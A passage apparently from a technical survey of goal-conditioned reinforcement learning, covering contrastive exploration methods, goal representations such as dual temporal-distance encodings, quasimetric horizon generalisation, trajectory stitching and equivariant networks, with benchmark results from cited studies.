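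To test whether the network version avoids exhaustive search, the researchers compared it with a novelty-seeking agent in a continuous maze of four rooms. The novelty-seeking agent used PPO, an on-policy algorithm, together with random network distillation (RND), which gives a bonus in states where a trained network poorly predicts the output of another network. In one variant of the maze, a room contained an extra coordinate that changed at random on every step. In another, the agent could move freely along an extra dimension that had nothing to do with reaching the goal. After 300,000 steps, the two agents had covered these fractions of the cells:

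| Maze | Single-goal contrastive RL | PPO with RND |
|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| With a random coordinate in one room | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| With an irrelevant dimension | 0.40 | 0.65 |

In the ordinary maze, the single-goal agent reached the goal in 98% of attempts and the other agent in 90%. The random coordinate lowered these rates by about 8% and 11%. The low coverage in the last two rows is an advantage if the designer cares only about the one target, because the agent spent less time on states that couldn't help it reach that target. It would be a drawback if the designer later wanted the agent to reach goals along the extra dimension.

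### Heading for what looks like the goal

If similarity works as a reward, the agent should go to places that resemble the goal even when they are not the goal. Bastankhah and colleagues checked this in three ways.

First, they stopped training at several points and moved the agent's starting position closer to the goal. The agent went to the nearest region with high similarity instead of the goal, even where a shorter path led directly to the goal.

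Next, they fixed the embeddings in a patch of the top-right room to match the goal's. The agent visited that room far more often than in an unaltered run. Even when it reached the real goal, it often detoured through the patch. These episodes count as successes because the agent only has to touch the goal at some point, so the success rate alone would not reveal the detours.

In the third test, the researchers gave every state in one room the negative of the goal's embedding. The agent stayed out of that room during and after training, and found other routes to the goal. The researchers suggest that designers could use this to keep agents out of dangerous areas. But negative similarity only lowers the agent's return, so an agent that maximises return might still go through the room if every other route were long enough. The designer also has to know in advance which states to mark.

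The agent fails for the same reason it explores, which is that many wrong places look like the goal to it. Before the first success, this resemblance leads the agent to visit those places, and visiting them without finding the goal removes the resemblance. This correction works only while the agent is training, so an agent that has stopped learning can return to the same wrong place in every episode. In the patch experiment the researchers prevented the correction by holding the embeddings fixed, and in the first test they had frozen the policy.

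The tests show that look-alikes attract the agent, but not how often look-alikes arise without interference. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example suggesting that they can arise this way. In one run in a large ant maze, contrastive RL stalled before reaching its goal. The states with embeddings close to the goal's formed a diffuse region that extended into parts of the maze the policy never visited. The paper warns against treating this as the cause of the failure, because the actor's network takes the goal itself as input, not the embedding. The actor's training does depend on the critic, however.

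A related weakness is that the critic is inaccurate for rarely visited goals. *ViSA* (Nakamura, Yamanokuchi and colleagues, 2026) generates additional examples of hard-to-visit states and uses them to make the embeddings more consistent. This improved the value estimates for such goals in simulation and on real robots.

### Rewarding steps with unpredictable futures

In the single-goal method, exploration is a by-product of pursuing a target. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, used similar embeddings to explore without any goal. Their method, C-TeC, trains a contrastive critic on the agent's own trajectories and then pays the agent a reward equal to the distance between two embeddings:

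$$r(s,a) = \left\lVert \phi(s,a) - \psi(s_f) \right\rVert$$

where $s_f$ is a state that the agent reached later in the same trajectory. The reward is high when the critic wouldn't have expected that future from that step. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, SAC or PPO, then maximises the reward.

If the critic were perfect, the expected reward would be, up to a constant,

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(s_f \mid s,a)}{p(s_f)}\right] = H(s_f \mid s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\ln p(s_f)\right]$$

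This is the negative of the logarithm that a contrastive critic estimates. The first term on the right, an entropy, rewards steps that could lead to many different futures. The second term rewards futures that are common in the buffer.

Suppose the buffer contains four places in equal shares. A step that always leads to the same one scores $-\ln 4$, about $-1.39$. A step that leads to two of them equally often scores $-0.69$, and one that leads to all four equally often scores 0. In a different buffer, a step that always leads to a place making up 1% of the contents scores $-4.6$. With a perfect critic, C-TeC would therefore discourage the rare goals that Skew-Fit and SUN favour.

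A small example by Mohamed and colleagues shows this preference. The agent chooses between a branch where it moves quickly to the end and one where it stays in place 90% of the time. With C-TeC, the agent took the fast branch, and most of its visits were to the last state there. It took the slow branch with ETD, an earlier method that rewards distance in time from the states already visited in the episode.

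So the formula alone doesn't explain why the agent explores. Part of the reason is that the learned critic is imperfect and gives a high reward where it can't yet predict the future, which tends to be in places the agent is only beginning to explore. New states also enter the buffer and change which states are common. Mohamed and colleagues argue that the process has no stable point that is easy to reach, but they analyse only one step ahead, assume a perfect critic, and call their assumptions very unrealistic.

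The experiments give stronger support. The researchers tested C-TeC with a simulated ant and a simulated humanoid in mazes, and with a robot arm that could move a cube between bins. They counted the different positions that the ant, the humanoid and the cube reached over five runs per method. C-TeC reached more positions than two curiosity methods based on prediction errors (RND and one other), a method that spreads states out in a space of learned image-style features, and random action. With C-TeC, the humanoid also learned to jump over the wall of its maze, which it didn't learn with any other method.

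C-TeC covered more of the ant maze the longer it trained, reaching 1,119 positions after 30 million steps, 1,916 after 50 million and 2,500 after 500 million. In Craftax-Classic, the simpler version of the survival game, C-TeC unlocked more achievements than the other exploration methods without any reward from the game.

C-TeC's results against ETD were mixed. The two covered about the same amount of the ant maze. C-TeC did better with the humanoid, though its runs varied more, and ETD did better with the arm. C-TeC was clearly ahead in Crafter, a similar survival game. Unlike ETD, C-TeC doesn't need a memory of each episode or a special network to measure distances in time.

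As in the single-goal experiments, replacing the two embeddings with a single network led to poor exploration. C-TeC also depended on scaling the embeddings to length 1, and the best distance measure differed between the robots and Craftax. Random noise did not distract the agent, which still visited every cell of a 256 by 256 grid with a noisy region. Noise that changes independently at each step does not help the critic recognise a future state, so training does not push the embeddings to represent it.

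These tests measured where the agent went and what it achieved in the games, but not whether it could return to a chosen place on command. C-TeC's policy takes no goal as an input, so reaching a chosen goal would require training a separate goal-conditioned policy on the data it collects. The single-goal method trains such a policy as it explores, but the designer has to supply a target.

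## Representing goals

The policy receives the selector's goal as a list of numbers, and the designer decides what those numbers describe. Coordinates are the simplest choice when the goal is a place. An agent with a camera can receive a picture of the desired result. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared a mask that marks the target object's pixels with four other descriptions: a close-up image, an arbitrary label, the object's position and an embedding of its written description. Other methods train a network to produce an embedding of the goal, or describe the goal by its distance in steps from other places. This choice could affect exploration because it influences which goals the network treats as similar, and therefore what it carries over from practised goals to new ones.

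### Close together but many steps apart

Two goals can have similar coordinates even when the walk between them is long, as in the bent corridor. Cells 6 and 7 are neighbours with a thin wall between them. If the passage runs one row above the corridor, the walk from 6 to 7 takes 25 steps: 11 left, one up, 12 right and one down. An agent at cell 5 must step right for goal 6 and left for goal 7, yet its network receives almost the same numbers for both goals. Neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so the policy will probably step right for both goals until it learns to distinguish them.

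The agent's own position causes the same problem. In *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*, Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018) gave a value network the coordinates of an agent that moved at random through two sealed rooms, only one of which contained a reward. The correct value was zero everywhere in the other room. The network's errors stayed close to the wall when it learned from complete recorded returns, but spread through the whole room when it learned from its own estimate of the next state's value, as most critics do.

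They also calculated how far such an error spreads along a row of cells. Suppose the network wrongly gives the cell beside the wall a value of $\alpha$, and the agent steps away from the wall 40% of the time and towards it 60% of the time. The error ten cells away is then about 5% of $\alpha$ at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 64% at $\gamma = 0.99$. A hand-made embedding that moved the two sides of each wall further apart removed the error, and embeddings that the network learned from the recorded trajectories removed part of it.

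Temporal distance, the least expected number of steps from one state to another, accounts for walls. It can differ by direction, since jumping off a ledge is quicker than climbing back. The next section covers quasimetrics, which allow for this difference. *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2019) showed that a network can learn such distances from experience. In an S-shaped maze, its estimates took the walls into account. *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026) trained an embedding in which the straight-line distance between two maze positions reflects the minimum number of steps between them.

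### A goal as a list of distances

Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, proposed describing a goal entirely by its temporal distances from all other states. They define the distance through the best achievable successor value $V^*$, with the episode ending at the goal:

$$d^*(s,g) = \log_\gamma V^*(s,g)$$

In a deterministic environment, $d^*$ is the length of the shortest path to the goal. In a stochastic one, it can differ from the expected number of steps. For example, if the only useful action reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leaves the agent stuck forever, the expected number of steps is infinite, but $d^*$ is about 70 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

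The dual representation of a goal is the function that gives $d^*(s,g)$ for every state $s$. With finitely many states it is just a list of numbers. Suppose a building has five cells, A to E, in a single path that folds back on itself, so that B and E lie on opposite sides of a thin wall:

| Goal | Coordinates | From A | From B | From C | From D | From E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
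| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | (0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| D | (1, 0) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

B's coordinates are as close to E's as to C's. In the lists of distances, B's entries differ from C's by at most 1, but from E's by up to 3.

Park and colleagues prove that this representation is sufficient for optimal control, meaning that some policy that receives only the current state and the list of distances does as well as the best possible policy. The proof constructs the policy

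$$\pi(s,g) = \arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\gamma^{\,d^*(s',g)}\right]$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. An agent at C with goal E looks up the distances from its two neighbours, finds 3 for B and 1 for D, and moves to D.

However, sufficiency is a weak requirement. An arbitrary label for each goal also meets it, because a policy could store the right action for every pair of state and label. The theorem doesn't show that a network will learn more easily from distances than from labels or coordinates.

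The second theorem does distinguish distances from raw observations. Suppose each cell has a lamp that flickers at random, so that E can look lit or dark. The lamp doesn't affect movement or success, so both views of E have the same distance from every cell, and so the same representation. The theorem requires each observation to come from only one underlying state, so it doesn't cover cells that look identical. It also assumes that success depends only on the underlying state. That assumption would fail if the designer required an exact match with the lit picture, because the lamp would then be part of the goal.

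A real environment has too many states to list, so one option is to represent each goal only by its distances from a few landmarks. In the five-cell building, landmarks A and E are enough to tell all the goals apart. If C is the only landmark, B and D are both represented by a distance of 1, although an agent at C has to move in opposite directions to reach them.

### Where the representation helped

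Park and colleagues first tried exact distances from 64 random landmarks in Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a button toggles its own light and its neighbours'. The agent learned faster and solved more puzzles than with the raw board. But they encoded both the goal and the agent's current board as distances, so the result doesn't show which encoding helped.

Their main tests used a learned approximation without landmarks. A critic estimates the value as an inner product, $V(s,g) = \psi(s)^\top\varphi(g)$, and the policy receives the embedding $\varphi(g)$ as its goal. This embedding summarises the distances to the goal because its inner product with any state's $\psi(s)$ gives a value estimate that depends on the distance from that state.

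The tests used OGBench (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated tasks for offline learning, in which the agent trains on a fixed dataset and can't collect more data. OGBench has 85 datasets from eight kinds of environment. These include mazes for a moving point, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, and tasks in which a robot arm moves cubes or presses buttons. Each task has five test goals. A goal is normally a complete state, so in an ant maze it includes the joint angles even though only the ant's position counts for success.

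Across 13 tasks without images, the dual representation raised average success from 34% to 41% with GCIVL, an algorithm that trains a critic and then imitates the recorded actions that the critic rates highly. With contrastive RL (CRL), success rose from 33% to 39%, and with an algorithm that only imitates, from 20% to 23%. Averaging the published scores separately for the eight locomotion tasks and the five robot-arm tasks shows where the gains came from:

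| Algorithm | Locomotion, raw goal | Locomotion, dual | Robot arm, raw goal | Robot arm, dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCIVL | 37% | 36% | 30% | 50% |
| CRL | 46% | 46% | 11% | 27% |
| Imitation only | 28% | 31% | 8% | 11% |

With the two algorithms that train a critic, the whole gain came from the robot arm. The locomotion average combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. With GCIVL, success in the large ant maze rose from 16% to 28%, while success at dribbling a ball fell from 47% to 31%.

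On seven tasks with camera images, the dual representation was best or tied for best on five. Success in the larger ant maze rose from 26% to 40%. On the two button puzzles it scored zero, as did every other learned representation, while raw images scored 22% and 65%. The network's structure was probably the cause. A learned representation requires the network to process the goal image separately, whereas the ordinary network stacks the current and goal images from the first layer. When the researchers made the ordinary network process raw images separately, it also scored zero.

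### Perfect distances, then corrupted ones

If accurate distances make a goal easier to pursue, exact distances should work better than learned ones. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues tested this in five OGBench mazes in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026). They divided each maze into cells and computed the shortest-path distances from up to 256 landmarks to every cell. The policy and critic received these distances in place of the learned embedding, with everything else unchanged. The distances are exact for the map, but they ignore details such as how long the ant takes to turn around.

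The table gives the average success rates. The last column is the 95% confidence interval for the exact representation's advantage, in percentage points.

| Maze | Algorithm | Learned | Exact | Advantage of exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, medium | GCIVL | 70.9 | 62.7 | −15.6 to −0.7 |
| Point, large | GCIVL | 46.4 | 46.3 | −10.7 to 10.5 |
| Ant, medium | GCIVL | 76.5 | 68.4 | −17.2 to 1.1 |
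| Ant, large | GCIVL | 32.2 | 30.0 | −11.3 to 6.9 |
| Humanoid, medium | GCIVL | 27.8 | 34.2 | 1.5 to 11.4 |
| Point, medium | CRL | 37.8 | 57.4 | 5.4 to 33.7 |
| Point, large | CRL | 35.4 | 43.0 | −18.8 to 34.1 |
| Ant, medium | CRL | 94.6 | 92.5 | −13.8 to 9.7 |
| Ant, large | CRL | 82.2 | 80.8 | −5.1 to 2.2 |

Exact distances were clearly better in two comparisons and clearly worse in one. The other six showed no reliable difference, but several of their intervals are wide enough to include a difference of ten points or more.

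The learned distances might already have been good enough. To check, Sakib and colleagues added increasing amounts of fixed noise to the exact distances, either to all of them or only to the longest quarter. They then estimated the distance from a state to the goal as the shortest route through any landmark, and compared the ranking of these estimates with the true ranking. With the strongest noise on the long distances, nearby goals kept almost exactly the right order, while faraway goals tended towards the reverse order. Success in the large ant maze fell by only 6.4 points with GCIVL and 5.1 with CRL. Across all 16 noise settings in that maze, average success changed by at most 7.6 points, and every interval for the change included zero.

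They then replaced the distances with a list of random numbers for each cell, which identifies the goal's cell but contains no information about where that cell is. In the large ant maze, GCIVL succeeded in 31.9% of attempts with these random numbers, about the same as with exact or learned distances, and in 15.7% with the raw goal state. This suggests that the dual representation helped there mainly by separating the goal's location from the joint angles, and that the distances added little.

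Two results complicate this conclusion. In the large point maze, CRL scored 43.0% with exact distances and between 14.7% and 31.5% with corrupted ones, although the runs varied widely and each noise setting had only two. Accurate distances can also be useful to a network designed to use them. Sakib and colleagues tried cross-attention, in which the network uses the agent's state to select which landmark distances to use. With cross-attention in both the policy and the critic, GCIVL reached 63.2% in the large ant maze with exact distances but only 36.1% with learned ones.

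### Encoding the agent's own position

Sakib and colleagues next added the same random codes to the agent's current state instead of the goal. With GCIVL, success in the large ant maze was about 40 points higher than when the codes were added to the goal. Exact distances also worked, but slightly less well than random codes, so the benefit did not come from knowing the distances.

These codes require a map. To do without one, the researchers added position features, which pass the agent's coordinates $x$ and $y$ through 128 pairs of waves:

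$$\left[\,\sin(2\pi B\,(x,y)^\top),\ \cos(2\pi B\,(x,y)^\top)\,\right]$$

The matrix $B$ holds random numbers that set the direction and length of each wave and never change during training. The features contain no new information, since the network already receives $x$ and $y$. But the ant's state has 29 numbers, only two of which give its position, and the features describe that position with 256 more. Success in the large ant maze with GCIVL changed as follows:

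| Goal input | Ordinary state | With position features |
|---|---|---|
| Raw goal state | 15.7% | 71.0% |
| Learned dual representation | 32.2% | 83.9% |

The position features added more than 50 points with either goal input, while the learned goal representation added 13 to 17. In the humanoid maze, the features roughly doubled success. Even with them, GCIVL isn't the best method for the large ant maze, where CRL reached 83% and a hierarchical method reached 91% in the original OGBench tests.

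Rescaling the coordinates cut success to 7.1% and widening the policy network made no difference, so neither explains the gain. The best waves repeated about every eight cells, while the shortest, which separate the two sides of a thin wall most sharply, did worst. This pattern fits poorly with leakage through walls as the explanation. Sakib and colleagues leave the cause open.

For an agent that learns from fixed data in a maze, a designer should probably improve how the network receives the agent's position before refining the goal's distances. But changing the state input did not help in the point mazes, where position already makes up much of the four-number state, or in the robot-arm tasks, where no single pair of coordinates locates everything that matters. Sakib and colleagues did not test exact distances on the robot-arm tasks, where the learned dual representation had helped most.

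### Leaving out irrelevant details

Much of the difficulty in robot-arm tasks seems to come from goals that specify too much. A cube task may require only that the cube end up in the right place, but a complete goal state also fixes the arm's joints, the gripper and all the speeds. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026) compared several ways of relabelling the same offline data. Average success on robot-arm tasks was 24.5% with complete states as goals and 60.6% with only the coordinates used to judge success. The two kinds of goal gave almost the same result in the point mazes, where there is little to leave out.

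They also trained a single policy that receives the goal state and a mask marking which numbers in it have to match. A user can therefore ask for the cube's position in one episode and the gripper's position in the next without retraining. This policy succeeded in 55.0% of attempts on the robot-arm tasks. In the medium ant maze, training with masks lowered GCIVL's success rate from 82% to 54%.

These results do not isolate the effect of the goal input, because changing which numbers count also changes which recorded steps the algorithm labels as successes. The agents therefore trained on different rewards as well as different goal descriptions.

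A learned embedding can also leave out irrelevant details, depending on how it is trained. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) replaced an embedding from a value function with one trained to predict actions, and success rose. An embedding trained to reconstruct the whole goal did less well, because it had to keep the irrelevant details.

### Goals the agent has not reached

The random codes worked on OGBench data that already covered the mazes. The data records an agent walking to random places, so the network can learn from examples what each code means. An exploring agent has no such data for places it hasn't reached. As in the straight corridor, the network can't work out what an arbitrary code for an unvisited cell means from the codes it has already learned. The test therefore doesn't show that the goal's encoding is unimportant for exploration.

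Learned distances have a similar limitation. In the bent corridor, they can correct the network's straight-line estimate only after the agent has found the way round, so they can't help it find the passage.

In *ChronoSRL*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained a critic for agents that collect their own data, so that the distance between its embeddings matched the number of steps the agent took to reach a goal. In an ant maze with the goal behind a wall, the embedding distances then mostly followed the number of steps. Without this training, they followed the number of steps and the straight-line distance about equally. But agents with and without the training learned equally fast, averaging 801 and 800 steps at the goal per 1,000-step episode over the whole of training.

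In the hardest ant maze, the same training raised the average only from 647 to 682, and the average still reached 674 when the researchers shuffled the step counts among the examples. But adding the training to an earlier method raised the average there from 143 to 335. All these agents received the goal as plain coordinates, so the experiments show how distances affect a critic, not how they work as a description of the goal.

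The representation has a more direct effect when the agent chooses its own goals, because it determines which goals the agent can choose. In *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (Péré and Sigaud, 2018), a simulated arm picked goals from a space that a network had learned from observations, and it explored as well as it did with hand-designed features. *Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces* (Laversanne-Finot and Péré, 2018) found that, with several objects or distractions in view, agents explored better when separate parts of the representation described separate features of the scene than when the representation mixed them together. The separation also let the agent choose goals by learning progress, as GRIMGEP does, with progress measured separately for each part.

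## Reaching goals further away than those practised

Early in training, relabelling gives an agent practice mostly at reaching nearby goals. Whether it can then reach distant goals depends on a property that Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, call horizon generalisation. A policy has this property if being optimal for nearby goals, from every state, implies that it is also optimal for distant ones.

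They trace it to another property, planning invariance. A planning-invariant policy takes the same action whether it is commanded to reach a goal or a waypoint on a shortest route to that goal. Splitting a long trip into short ones gives such a policy no advantage, because it already acts as if the trip had been split.

### A proof by doubling

The argument uses a kind of distance called a quasimetric. The distance from a state to itself is 0, every other distance is positive, and going through a waypoint $w$ is never shorter than the direct distance:

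$$d(s,g) \le d(s,w) + d(w,g)$$

A quasimetric obeys this triangle inequality, as ordinary distances do, but it may differ by direction, as temporal distance can. Myers and colleagues use the successor distance, which is the temporal distance $d^*$ multiplied by the constant $\ln(1/\gamma)$. Their policy picks the action that minimises the successor distance.

Suppose a hallway has 33 cells, numbered 0 to 32, and the policy takes a shortest route between any two cells up to 4 steps apart. The agent is at cell 0 and is given cell 8 as its goal. Cell 4 lies on the shortest route, so the distance from 0 to 4 plus the distance from 4 to 8 equals the distance from 0 to 8. An action that starts a shortest route to cell 4 therefore also starts one to cell 8, and planning invariance makes the policy take it. At cell 1, the same reasoning works with cell 5 as the waypoint. Once the agent reaches cell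 4, the goal is only 4 steps away, so by assumption the policy takes a shortest route to it.

The same reasoning works for any other pair, so the policy is optimal for every pair of cells up to 8 steps apart. Repeating the argument with 8 in place of 4 extends this to 16 steps, and repeating it again gives 32, the length of the hallway. Ten doublings would multiply the original distance by 1,024.

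The proof depends on several conditions:

- The policy has to minimise a quasimetric and be invariant to a planner that uses the same quasimetric to pick waypoints. Where two actions are equally good, it has to choose between them consistently. Invariance to some other planner is not enough.
- The distances have to be right, as the successor distance is by definition. The triangle inequality alone doesn't ensure this for a learned critic. If the critic correctly gives 4 steps for each half of the trip to cell 8, the inequality prevents it from giving more than 8 for the whole, but it could still give 5. Underestimates like this draw an agent to the wrong side of a wall.
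- Success means arriving at exactly the goal state, and in the main version each action has only one possible result. A longer version of the proof allows random results by replacing single goals and waypoints with probability distributions.
- The policy has to be optimal for near pairs across the whole state space, and no route may pass through a state outside it.

Without planning invariance, a policy can be optimal for every goal up to $H$ steps away and still take a wrong action for a goal $H+1$ steps away. Myers and colleagues construct such a policy. A lookup table with a separate entry for each goal could easily behave this way.

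### An unvisited doorway

The last condition matters most for exploration. Suppose cell 16 is a doorway that stayed shut throughout training. Some episodes started to its left and some to its right, and the agent has mastered reaching any cell up to 4 steps away on the same side. Then someone opens the door and tells the agent to go from cell 12 to cell 20.

The trip is 8 steps long, so the first doubling should cover it. The only waypoint within 4 steps of both ends is cell 16, but the agent has mastered neither the trip from 12 to 16 nor the trip from 16 to 20. Moving the waypoint doesn't help, because every route across includes the steps from 15 to 16 and from 16 to 17, two near pairs that the agent has never practised. The doubling step is logically valid, but it starts from a false assumption, so every later doubling has the same gap. Trips that stay on one side are unaffected.

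The theorem therefore covers new pairs of known states, but not states the agent has never visited. Myers and colleagues leave such states out of their analysis because covering them would require further assumptions about symmetries in the environment. A network might still send the agent through the doorway if "go right" happens to carry over, as in the straight corridor, but the proof gives no reason to expect it. Horizon generalisation can bring an exploring agent back to the edge of the region it has visited, even from far away, but doesn't explain how the agent gets past that edge.

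### How quickly success falls with distance

Learned policies succeed less often each time the distance to the goal doubles. Myers and colleagues write $\eta$ for the fraction of its success rate that a policy keeps at each doubling. If a policy always reaches goals 4 steps away and $\eta$ is 0.8, it reaches 80% of goals at 8 steps, 64% at 16 and 51% at 32. With $\eta = 0.5$, these figures are 50%, 25% and 12.5%.

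They also add up the success rates over all distances to get a policy's "reach". With the near distance as the unit, a policy with $\eta = 0.1$ has a reach of only 1.125, while at 0.5 or above the reach is infinite. Even with infinite reach, a policy with $\eta = 0.5$ succeeds only about once in a thousand attempts when the near distance has been doubled ten times.

In the simplest experiment, an agent moved at random through a maze for 3,000 episodes of 50 steps. Only 14% of start-goal pairs had any recorded trajectory between them. One policy used the average recorded number of steps as its distances. A second policy first corrected these distances by repeatedly replacing each with the shortest total through any waypoint until none changed, which turns them into a quasimetric. The second policy succeeded almost as often on distant goals as on near ones, and giving it waypoints made little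 difference. The correction is close to Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find shortest paths, so this result mostly confirms that the argument works.

The researchers then trained contrastive critics in the same maze. The critic that fed the state and goal embeddings into a general-purpose network generalised worst to more distant goals. Critics that used the straight-line distance between embeddings had an $\eta$ of about 0.5, and CMD-1, whose critic is a quasimetric by construction, had an $\eta$ of about 0.8. Across these methods, those that gained least from waypoints tended to keep the most success at long distances. A random policy was the exception. It gains nothing from waypoints because it ignores its goal, but it is poor at reaching even nearby goals, so it has little success to keep at longer distances.

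The researchers varied a simulated ant's starting position and trained it only on goals up to 10 metres away. Every method they tested succeeded less often as goals got further away, and both the learning algorithm and the form of the critic affected how much success fell. In an ant maze and with a humanoid, they compared success at 5 metres with success at 10, 15 with 30, and 25 with 50. CMD-1 again generalised better than contrastive RL with straight-line distance.

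Tests on fixed datasets show a similar decline in larger mazes. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, gathered published success rates for OGBench and added their own method, S²AW:

| Method | Ant, medium | Ant, large | Ant, giant | Humanoid, medium | Humanoid, large | Humanoid, giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCIVL | 72% | 16% | 0% | 24% | 2% | 0% |
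| QRL | 88% | 75% | 14% | 21% | 5% | 1% |
| CRL | 95% | 83% | 16% | 60% | 24% | 3% |
| HIQL | 96% | 91% | 65% | 89% | 49% | 12% |
| SAW | 97% | 90% | 73% | 88% | 46% | 35% |
| S²AW | 97% | 93% | 87% | 90% | 57% | 39% |

QRL has a quasimetric critic, but its success falls about as steeply as that of contrastive RL (CRL), so a quasimetric alone does not prevent the drop. The three methods whose success falls least all use waypoints. HIQL has one policy that picks a waypoint and another that pursues it. SAW trains a single policy to copy the actions a short-range policy would take to reach a waypoint on the way to the goal, which in effect trains directly for planning invariance.

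### Joining pieces of separate trajectories

The doubling argument can also serve as a rule for training a critic. In Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), *Transitive RL*, the value of a long trip comes from the values of its two parts:

$$V(s,g) \leftarrow \max_{w}\ V(s,w)\,V(w,g)$$

The values multiply because discount factors multiply, so $0.99^4 \times 0.99^4 = 0.99^8$. In the best case, learning the value of a 1,000-step trip takes about 10 rounds of updates, whereas the ordinary Bellman update needs about 1,000 rounds and can add some error in each.

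But searching over every possible waypoint tends to select the one whose value the critic overestimates most, such as a cell just behind a wall. The method therefore considers only states that the agent visited between $s$ and $g$ in a single recorded trajectory, and with this restriction it worked on robot tasks of more than 1,000 steps. The rule assumes that each action has only one possible result. *GTRL* (2026) adds a one-step update to keep the values accurate when an action can have several.

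Many long trips require stitching, which means combining trajectories that the agent recorded separately. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, tested this on a 6 by 6 grid divided into quarters. During training, the agent carried boxes from one quarter to an adjacent one. In the test, it had to carry them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it could do by making two practised trips in a row.

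With one box, deep Q-learning was nearly perfect on the diagonal trips. Its Bellman updates let information pass from one trajectory to another. Contrastive RL and a related method, which learn from complete recorded outcomes, did much worse on the diagonal trips than on the practised ones. Deep Q-learning also got worse as the number of boxes grew, and it never succeeded with four.

The agent likely fails for the same kind of reason as in the unvisited doorway example. It should move all the boxes to the adjacent quarter before moving any to the final one. If it takes one box ahead to the final quarter, the boxes lie in three different quarters, an arrangement that never occurred in training.

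In another test, no route could lead to an unseen state. The agent trained with some boxes already on their targets and then had to move every box. Contrastive RL generalised well, even when it had practised moving only three of four boxes. A larger critic narrowed the gap between practised and new tasks more than the choice between the two kinds of learning did. A quasimetric critic made the results worse. Bortkiewicz and colleagues suggest that, because every trip on the grid takes equally long in both directions, a critic that allows for differences only adds complications.

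Stitching has also worked over much longer distances. In *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a quasimetric critic with waypoints at varying distances along recorded trajectories. They built an ant maze 50% larger than any in OGBench, where the test trips were up to 1,000% longer than the training trajectories. Their method did better than earlier offline methods on tasks of up to 4,000 steps, and a real robot arm trained from camera images could carry out separately recorded tasks in sequence. Their theorem assumes that the data include every action in every state, a condition much like the one in the doubling proof, and guarantees only that the new policy does at least as well as the one that collected the data.

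### Training on distant goals instead

If practice on near goals doesn't carry over to distant ones, the designer could relabel with distant goals from the start. *Joint World Action Models through Differentiable Trajectory Optimization* (2026) gives some support for this. It trained robot controllers on horizons of 10, 25, 50 and 100 steps and tested each on goals at the same four distances. The best training horizon generally grew with the distance of the test goals, though it didn't always equal that distance.

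Zhou and colleagues found that training on distant goals can make a policy worse at reaching near ones. They tested each policy with perfect waypoints at a fixed distance and varied only how far ahead the relabelled goals lay in training. Policies that imitated recorded actions got much worse as the training goals moved further away, while policies trained by reinforcement learning declined less.

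Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that a distant goal carries less information about the current action. Suppose the data show a robot arm stacking three cubes in every possible order. A goal taken from a few steps ahead shows which cube the arm is about to move. The final arrangement is the same for all six orders, so it doesn't show which cube to lift first. They prove that, given the current state, the information a future state carries about the current action never increases as that state moves further ahead. A policy trained mostly on uninformative goals learns to rely on the current state, so it responds weakly to near goals too.

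Policies could still do well when the relabelling rule included distant goals but favoured near ones. S²AW trains the long-range policy to respond to changes in the state as a short-range policy does. This raised success with three cubes from 4% with SAW to 30%.

### Goals in regions without practice

A goal can also be new because it lies in a part of the environment where the agent never practised. The agent then has to extrapolate, and the data and training method affect how well it does so. *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of this problem for agents that learn from fixed data. Its simplest environment was an open plane. The training goals lay mostly along the upper half of a circle, while the test goals lay all the way around that circle and another twice as large.

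The best action on an open plane depends only on the difference between the goal and the current position, so an agent that learns this rule can reach any goal. Agents trained by imitation learned this rule from clean expert data but not from noisy data. Agents trained with CQL, which lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data, stayed in the upper half unless they had a lot of varied data. Lowering these values protects an offline agent from untested actions, but the agent often needs those actions to reach a new region. The most reliable methods imitated the recorded actions but gave more weight to those that a critic rated highly.

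The researchers then tested 26 tasks with simulated robot arms and hands, 17 of them involving regions missing from the data. Their weighted method averaged 91% success on the familiar tasks and 71% on the other 17. CQL with hindsight relabelling fell from 69% to 47%, and plain imitation from 60% to 22%. When the data contained only low goals for a lifted box, imitation reached 72% of low goals and 3% of high ones, while the weighted method reached 99% and 78%.

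### Built-in symmetry

A designer who knows that two regions work in the same way can build this into the network. In Tangri, Huang and colleagues (2025), *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, the network treats rotated versions of a scene on a table as equivalent. Suppose the box is at $(2,1)$, its goal is at $(4,1)$ and the arm should push right. A quarter turn moves the box to $(-1,2)$ and the goal to $(-1,4)$, and the right action becomes a push away from the robot, in the direction of increasing $y$. If $\rho$ is a rotation, then

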